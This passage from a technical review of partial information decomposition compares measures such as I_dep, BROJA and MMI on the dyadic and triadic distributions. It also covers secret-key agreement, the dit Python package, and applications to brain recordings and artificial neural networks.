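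I_dep gives each source 0.238 bits of unique information when p is at most 1/2. Above that, the second term is smaller, and the unique information falls to 0 at p = 1, where the sources are identical. Over the same range, redundancy rises from 0.074 to 0.311 bits. Synergy falls from 0.451 bits at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1/2 and stays at 0 for larger p.

The graphs therefore have a kink at p = 1/2, which James and colleagues count among the measure's shortcomings but also defend. One source showing 0 doubles the odds that Z is 0, from 1:1 to 2:1. If the sources were independent pieces of evidence, two zeros would give odds of 4:1, which are the actual odds at p = 1/2. Two zeros are stronger evidence than that when p is below 1/2, which looks like synergy, and weaker when p is above 1/2, which looks like redundancy. The defence is reasonable for this family, though it does not show that every kink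 marks a real change.

The minimum also prevents negative parts. With the second term alone, which Zwick's work had already suggested, the AND gate would have a redundancy of 0.311 − 0.5 = −0.189 bits. With the first term alone, the identical sources at p = 1 would each have 0.238 bits of unique information, and synergy would be negative.

### Synergy without a three-way dependency

The AND gate has synergy under all these measures, although its pairwise tables determine it completely. James and colleagues call this nonholistic synergy. Holistic synergy is the part that only the full three-way table can account for, and it equals the rise between the last two rows of the lattice table. This rise is 1 bit for the triadic distribution, so all of its synergy is holistic. The rise is 0 for AND, so all 0.270 bits of its synergy are nonholistic.

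Given this distinction, a positive synergy is not evidence of a three-way dependency. I_dep can separate the two kinds of synergy because total synergy is never less than the holistic part.

### Axioms and shortcomings

With two sources, I_dep satisfies Williams and Beer's axioms and the identity axiom, and every part of the decomposition is non-negative. James and colleagues described it as the only measure that has non-negative parts and satisfies the identity axiom, but whose redundancy is not determined by the joint distributions of each source with the target. The 2026 review by Liardi and colleagues lists one other measure with these properties, I_RAV, which is unpublished but available in dit.

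Unlike BROJA, I_dep lacks the Blackwell property. This property, based on David Blackwell's ordering of sources, holds that a source has no unique information exactly when the other source is at least as useful for every decision about the target. The two sources of an AND gate have identical tables with the target, so they are equally useful, and by this property neither should have unique information. James and colleagues side with Ince, who used a game-theoretic argument to reject this conclusion. Someone choosing a single source for a decision has good reason to prefer BROJA.

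Liardi and colleagues also find that I_dep is not additive, which seems a more serious defect. Suppose we combine an AND gate with an independent system from the family above, with p = 1. Taken separately, X has 0.230 bits of unique information in the AND gate and none in the other system. For the combined system, the first terms add up to 0.467 and the second terms to 0.5, so I_dep gives 0.467 bits, about twice the total for the separate systems. BROJA is additive.

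I_dep also does not give a full decomposition for more than two sources. A decomposition with three sources has 18 parts. The seven mutual informations and three unique informations leave at least eight of them undetermined, although dit can fill in some simple cases with extra rules. BROJA has the same limitation.

Finally, the values have no clear operational meaning. For the pointwise unique distribution, I_dep assigns 1/4 bit to each of the four parts, unlike any other measure that James and colleagues considered. They explain that once one source's link to the target is in place, adding the other raises the total by only 1/4 bit, but they could not say what this value means operationally.

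### Secret keys as a test of unique information

Unique information can be defined in cryptographic terms, which gives it a concrete meaning. One source and the target try to agree on a secret key while the other source eavesdrops, and the unique information is the rate at which they succeed. This rate depends on who may send public messages, so the definition has four versions. In *Unique Information and Secret Key Agreement*, James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield (2018) tested whether each version fits the PID equations.

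The equations imply that I[X:Z] − U_X equals I[Y:Z] − U_Y, since both are the redundancy. The test case has four equally likely outcomes for X, Y and Z: 000, 011, 020 and 101. Here I[X:Z] is 0.311 bits and I[Y:Z] is 0.5 bits.

| Who may send messages | U_X | U_Y | Redundancy from X | Redundancy from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| The source | 0 | 0.5 | 0.311 | 0 |
| The target | 0 | 0.189 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
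| Both | at most 0.189 | 0.5 | at least 0.123 | 0 |

Only the version in which the target communicates is consistent. James and colleagues searched extensively for a counterexample to it and found none, but they have no proof. Some caution is in order, because a few months earlier they had reported encouraging results from similar searches for two-way communication in *A Perspective on Unique Information* (James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield, 2018), before this example ruled it out.

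They also used the keys to explain why people disagree about PID. In the camel intuition, named after the joke that a camel is a horse designed by a committee, the sources jointly produce the target. In the elephant intuition, named after the blind men who each feel one part of an elephant, the sources are partial views of the target. For the pointwise unique distribution, a source that can send messages can signal when it is not 0, which gives it and the target a shared key averaging 1/2 bit per outcome. This matches the camel intuition, in which each source alone supplies the answer half the time. If only the target can send messages, no key is possible, because the target's value does not show which source has the answer. In the elephant intuition, both sources receive the same description of the target with half of it erased, so neither has unique information.

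BROJA follows the elephant intuition, and the complaint that it inflates redundancy comes from the camel intuition. James and colleagues suggest choosing between the two intuitions by context. The camel intuition fits the McGurk effect, where seeing one speech sound and hearing another makes people perceive a third, because the stimuli produce the perception. The elephant intuition fits two simultaneous scans of one tumour. This distinction helps explain the disagreement, but it does not support I_dep, which matches neither intuition.

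The secret-key work also complicates the idea of holistic synergy. Suppose three parties receive the same random bit, but each copy is independently erased with probability p. This distribution has some third-level connected information, which I_dep and BROJA count as synergy. Yet with two-way communication, any two parties can agree on a key at rate p(1−p)², which equals the conditional mutual information and so leaves no synergy. The paper also gives the redundancy as zero, but by the PID equations it is (1−p)³. An XOR, by contrast, has 1 bit of third-level connected information but yields no key. Third-level connected information may therefore combine two things, only one of which two communicating parties can extract.

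### The dit package

James and colleagues did these calculations with dit, their Python package for discrete information theory. According to dit's history, it began in April 2007 as one module of a larger package at Davis and became a separate project in January 2013. James, Ellison and Crutchfield (2018) described it in the *Journal of Open Source Software*. The package computes entropies, several multivariate versions of mutual information, common informations, connected information, bounds on secret-key rates and PIDs.

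The package offers many rival measures because its authors did not think any single one was best for every purpose. James and colleagues count at least four reasonable ways to extend mutual information to several variables, none of which keeps every interpretation of the original. They call the choice between them "context-dependent". A user can run several measures on the same distribution and see whether a conclusion depends on which one is used. By late 2026, dit included about 30 variants of PID. Its contributors include Ince, Artemy Kolchinsky and Tobias Mages, who have all proposed rival measures.

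The dyadic and triadic distributions come with the package, so a few lines are enough to compare them:

```python
import dit
from dit.example_dists import dyadic, triadic
from dit.multivariate import coinformation
from dit.pid import PID_dep

for d in (dyadic, triadic):
    print(dit.shannon.entropy(d), coinformation(d))
    print(PID_dep(d))
```

The first line of output for each distribution shows 3 bits of entropy and a co-information of 0, up to rounding. The tables that follow differ. Their "pi" column contains the decomposition, where {0} and {1} are the unique parts, {0:1} is the synergy and {0}{1} is the redundancy. To compare other measures, one can replace `PID_dep` with `PID_BROJA` or `PID_WB`, the original I_min.

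The latest release is dit 2.4, from November 2026. The project is active, with 173 commits by four committers in the year to September 2026, according to ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software. But it depends heavily on James, who has made about 70% of all its commits.

For measured data, the word "discrete" in the package's description is important. Most of the measures need a table of probabilities, so a user with voltages or prices first has to sort them into bins. Ten bins for each of three variables give 1,000 cells, and a few hundred measurements leave most of them empty. Mutual information computed directly from such a table tends to come out too high, and different bins can give different decompositions. Version 2.4 has 17 estimators of entropy, many of which correct for small samples, and tools for comparing results with randomized data. But `PID_dep` takes the table as given,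 so any error in it carries over to the result. (Gaussian data can avoid binning, since there is a separate Gaussian form of I_dep.)

Filling the empty cells with small probabilities creates another problem. The dit manual warns that Bayesian methods that never set a probability to zero can systematically mislead users about which variables are independent. Small probabilities also matter for the AND gate, because its pairwise tables determine its joint distribution only if some of their entries are exactly zero.

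## Later tests, and use on brains and neural networks, 2017 to 2026

Researchers who propose new measures of dependence often test them on James and Crutchfield's two distributions. The first such tests appeared in two papers written in response to the 2016 preprint, before the final article came out.

### Placing the third bit

James and Crutchfield had objected in their preprint that PID accounts for only two of the triadic distribution's three bits. In *The Partial Entropy Decomposition*, Ince (2017) therefore stopped treating one variable as the target and split the joint entropy of all three. The method computes co-information for each outcome and counts only the positive values as shared entropy.

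In the dyadic distribution, each pair of variables shares 1 bit, which accounts for all 3 bits. In the triadic distribution, all three variables share 1 bit. Each variable also shares 1 bit with the other two taken jointly, and a correction of −1 bit allows for the overlap between these three parts. An XOR alone has the same three 1-bit parts and the same correction, which add up to its 2 bits of entropy. The bit is missing because a PID with a single target covers only one of the XOR's two bits.

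Ince computes the three-way sharing on the maximum-entropy distribution with the same pairwise tables as the original, and notes that the single shared bit would not appear otherwise. Connected information uses the same distribution to separate the pair.

*Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables* (2017) keeps PID but combines three decompositions, each with a different variable as the target. The dyadic distribution then has three unique bits, and the triadic one has one redundant and two synergistic bits. This also accounts for all three bits, with no negative part.

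### Measures built on single outcomes

Jansma (2022), in *Higher-Order Interactions and Their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence beyond Shannon-Information*, compares the log-probabilities of individual states. A three-way interaction uses two values of each variable, which makes eight states. It is the sum of the log-probabilities of the four states in which an odd number of variables have their second value, minus the sum for the other four. Most states in the two tables have probability zero, so Jansma gives those a tiny probability ε instead. With the values 0 and 3, the interaction is 0 for the dyadic distribution and log(ε/p), a large negative number, for the triadic one, where p is 1/8. The interactions for all choices of values add up to 0 for the dyadic distribution and 64 log(ε/p) for the triadic one.

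However, these totals depend on how the symbols are numbered. Swapping X's labels 0 and 1 in the dyadic table changes its total from 0 to 16 log(p/ε), although renaming symbols cannot change how the variables depend on one another. The method distinguishes the two tables as printed, but a nonzero total alone is not evidence of a three-way dependency.

Down and Mediano (2024), in *A Logarithmic Decomposition and a Signed Measure Space for Entropy*, split entropy into one piece for every set of two or more outcomes, which gives 247 pieces for a distribution with eight outcomes. A piece belongs to a variable if the variable takes different values within the set. The pieces that belong to all three variables add up to the co-information, which is 0 for both the dyadic and the triadic distribution. But if one adds up only the pieces whose sets contain two outcomes that differ in all three variables,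 the total is 0 for the dyadic distribution and 1 bit for the triadic one.

Down and Mediano argue that one can separate the pair without extending Shannon's theory, because every piece is a combination of ordinary entropies. But these are entropies of new variables, which group the joint outcomes of X, Y and Z differently, so the result agrees with the earlier finding that Shannon measures fail on the original variables but can succeed on processed ones.

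*A Partial Information Decomposition Based on Causal Tensors* (2020) also finds redundancy only in the triadic distribution. It represents that distribution as a chain, which is strange because the three variables are interchangeable.

### One scale for the PID measures

In *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026) give the fullest comparison of PID measures on the pair. The PID equations still hold if redundancy and synergy both rise by some amount and both unique parts fall by the same amount, so all the non-negative decompositions of a distribution lie on a line. Van Santen and colleagues locate each decomposition on that line by its overlap, the smaller of redundancy and synergy.

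For both of James and Crutchfield's distributions, the possible overlap ranges from 0 to 1 bit. It should be 0 for the dyadic distribution and 1 for the triadic one. A measure that uses only the mutual informations in the PID equations must give both distributions the same overlap, because those mutual informations are the same for both. One such measure is minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets redundancy to the smaller of I[X:Z] and I[Y:Z] and so always gives the largest possible overlap. Another is Hi-Fi, originally a method for judging the importance of features in a predictive model. Its information-theoretic form always gives zero overlap.

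| Measure | Dyadic: redundancy, synergy | Triadic: redundancy, synergy | Separates the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | No |
| I_dep | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Yes |
| BROJA | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Yes |
| I_ccs | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Yes |
| I_min | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | No |
| MMI | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | No |
| I± (Finn and Lizier) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | No |

In 2017, James and Crutchfield suggested that any "true" measure of redundancy would probably give the same decomposition of the pair, since four measures already agreed. They knew that I_min was an exception, and the table adds others. The suggestion could still hold if the exceptions are not true measures. That is plausible for MMI, which depends on only two numbers. It is harder to argue for I±, because Finn and Lizier deliberately gave up the identity axiom. The pair is therefore a fair test only for people who already think that two independent coins have no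 redundancy about a copy of both.

### Splitting co-information

Van Santen and colleagues also explain the zero co-information of the two distributions, using the maximum-entropy distribution with the same pairwise tables. This has the same entropies as the original for every single variable and every pair, so only the joint entropy of all three can differ. It follows that

I[X:Y:Z] = C₂ − T

where C₂ is the co-information of the maximum-entropy distribution and T is the third-level connected information. C₂ is the pairwise part and can have either sign. T is the triadic part and is never negative.

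| Distribution | Co-information | Pairwise part C₂ | Triadic part T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyadic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Triadic | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | −0.189 | −0.189 | 0 |
| AND, output flipped 10% of the time | −0.119 | −0.041 | 0.077 |

The split also leads to a new PID, the pairwise-reference PID, whose redundancy is C₂, or 0 if C₂ is negative. This PID separates the pair, and it has an overlap only when pairwise redundancy and a triadic part occur together.

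This measure is closely related to I_dep. Van Santen and colleagues show that I_dep's redundancy is the larger of C₂ and the mutual information the sources would have if they were independent given the target. For the AND gate these are −0.189 and 0.082 bits, so the redundancy is 0.082 bits, as James and colleagues had found. The new PID leaves out the mutual information term and gives the AND gate no redundancy.

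Several of the measures can be put in a common form. Each sets redundancy to the largest co-information, or 0 if none is positive, among distributions that share certain features with the original. Hi-Fi allows only the original itself. The pairwise-reference PID allows any distribution with the same three pairwise tables, and I_dep adds the one in which the sources are independent given the target. BROJA requires only the two source-target tables to match, and MMI only the two source-target mutual informations. A larger set can only raise the maximum, so for every distribution the overlaps have the order

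Hi-Fi ≤ pairwise-reference ≤ I_dep ≤ BROJA ≤ MMI

Van Santen and colleagues checked this on 800 random distributions, 600 with binary variables and 200 with three-valued ones, and found no violations. On a scale from 0 for Hi-Fi to 1 for MMI, I_dep's median was between 0.13 and 0.23, depending on the type of distribution. BROJA's median was 1.00 for binary variables and 0.63 for three-valued ones. I_dep was the only established non-negative measure that was usually close to Hi-Fi. Someone who switches from BROJA to I_dep will usually find less redundancy and synergy and more unique information in the same data, but the ordering does not show which measure is right.

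In the same tests, dit's BROJA routine stopped more than 0.001 bits short of the correct answer in 24% to 65% of cases, depending on the type of distribution, and the error reached 0.21 bits. The routine sometimes gave a negative part, although BROJA's parts cannot be negative. dit's I_dep routine was accurate to within 0.0004 bits.

### Why there is no agreed measure

To help sort out the rival measures, Liardi and colleagues collected the known theorems about the proposed properties and put them into an open-source program that uses an automatic theorem prover to check which properties can hold together. The best-known conflict involves the identity axiom, and Rauh and colleagues proved it for more than two sources. In their counterexample, A and B are independent coin flips, C is their XOR, and the target is a copy of all three.

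Any two of the sources determine the target, so B and C together contain everything that A provides. A therefore has 1 bit of redundancy with the pair (B,C). If no part is negative, this bit must be redundant between A and B, redundant between A and C, or available only from B and C together. But any two of the sources are independent, and the target is in effect a copy of them. They therefore have no redundancy under the identity axiom, and the PID equations then imply that they have no synergy. This rules out all three possibilities, so some part must be negative.

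This matters for data with many variables, because the PID equations leave one number undetermined for two sources, 11 for three and 151 for four.

### Recordings from the brain

James and Crutchfield illustrated the practical problem with a thought experiment. An experimenter places three probes in a cluster of neurons, and each probe touches two neurons. A probe reads 0 if both are quiet, 1 if only the first is active, 2 if only the second is active, and 3 if both are active. If the six neurons form three synchronized pairs, with the neurons of each pair on different probes, the readings can follow the dyadic distribution. If three of the neurons are synchronized and the other three are related by XOR, the readings follow the triadic distribution. No Shannon measure of the three readings, including transfer entropy, distinguishes the two distributions.

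The triadic part does distinguish them. Van Santen and colleagues recommend testing for it with a standard likelihood-ratio test, which compares the data with the best-fitting model without a three-way term. A test is necessary because the estimate of T tends to be positive even when the true value is 0. For three variables with four values each, the bias is about 19.5/N bits for N observations, or roughly 0.1 bits for 200 observations. In simulations with 2,000 observations of binary variables, the test detected triadic parts as small as 0.01 bits every time. Tables with many nearly empty cells need exact or simulated p-values instead.

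Many brain studies treat continuous measurements, such as voltages and blood-oxygen signals, as Gaussian. This assumption rules out a triadic part, whatever the data. Means and pairwise covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, which has more entropy than any other distribution with the same covariances. It is therefore its own maximum-entropy distribution, and T is 0. The same is true of the Gaussian copula, which first transforms each variable separately.

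Such a fit can miss much of the dependence in the two distributions. With the symbols 0 to 3 treated as numbers, every pair of variables has a correlation of 0.4 in the dyadic distribution and 0.2 in the triadic one. The Gaussian formula then gives 0.13 and 0.03 bits of mutual information, but the true value is 1 bit in both cases. Swapping the symbols 1 and 2 throughout the triadic table raises its correlations to 0.8, but the fitted Gaussian doesn't capture the XOR with either labeling.

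Gaussian data can still have synergy. Suppose two independent sources have correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 with the target. The co-information is then −0.150 bits, because knowing one source removes some of the variation that hides the effect of the other. Statisticians call this suppression, and it needs only pairwise correlations. For I_dep, Kay and Ince derived a simple Gaussian formula:

R = max{ I[X:Y:Z], −½ log₂(1 − r_X² r_Y²) }

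Here r_X and r_Y are the correlations of the sources with the target. In the example, the formula gives 0.068 bits of redundancy and therefore 0.218 bits of synergy. BROJA and MMI are identical for Gaussian variables with a single target, and both give 0.208 bits of redundancy and 0.357 bits of synergy. Synergy in a Gaussian brain study is therefore no evidence that three regions interact in a way that pairs cannot explain, and its size depends heavily on the measure.

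Sorting the measurements into bins does not necessarily solve the problem, because binning can create a triadic part that the original signals lacked. Splitting each of three Gaussian signals at its median avoids this. Reversing all three binary results then leaves the probabilities unchanged, and Van Santen and colleagues show that binary variables with this symmetry have no triadic part. This is not guaranteed for other cut points.

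MMI is popular in neuroscience and physiology because it is simple, but its definition can determine a result in advance. Van Santen and colleagues examine a preprint on symptom networks that used MMI to compare each symptom in turn with a single context variable combining all the other symptoms. The preprint reported that individual symptoms had zero or nearly zero unique information for every connection. MMI always gives a symptom zero unique information when the context is at least as informative about the target. A study that compares one brain region with all the others combined would have the same problem.

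### Artificial neural networks

Researchers also apply PID to artificial neural networks, where the variables may be inputs, neuron activations, or learned features. The choice of measure matters here too. BROJA and I_dep would distinguish three neurons that share bits in pairs from three that share one bit and obey an XOR, but MMI would give the same result for both.

One of the simulations by Van Santen and colleagues is close to a single artificial neuron. It multiplies two binary inputs by weights, adds a constant, and uses a sigmoid function to turn the sum into the probability that the output is 1. The triadic part of such a unit is exactly 0 for any weights. Yet 86% of about 600 random cases had synergy as measured by MMI, and 46% had no net synergy. Ranking neurons by MMI synergy to find joint computation could therefore select many that only add up their inputs.

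The triadic part also depends on where the noise enters. As its weights grow, a unit of this kind can approach an AND gate. MMI's synergy then rises from 0.04 to 0.50 bits, but the triadic part remains 0. But for a perfect AND gate whose output is flipped 10% of the time, the triadic part is 0.077 bits. The activations of a trained network are usually a fixed function of its input, so adding noise to them or binning them to measure information may change the result.

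The two distributions also suggest a limit on what pairwise statistics of activations, such as correlations or the mutual information between neurons, can show. This is an inference from the example, not a finding about a trained network. Suppose three neurons follow the triadic distribution, and an analyst has the complete joint table for every pair. The analyst can find the copied bit but not the XOR, because the tables would be identical if each neuron had the copied bit and an independent random bit. A map of a network built from pairwise similarities could therefore group these neurons correctly and still miss the rule that lets any two of them predict the third.

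Finding such a rule requires looking at the neurons three at a time. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 166 million triples, and checking them all would still not reveal a parity rule over four neurons.
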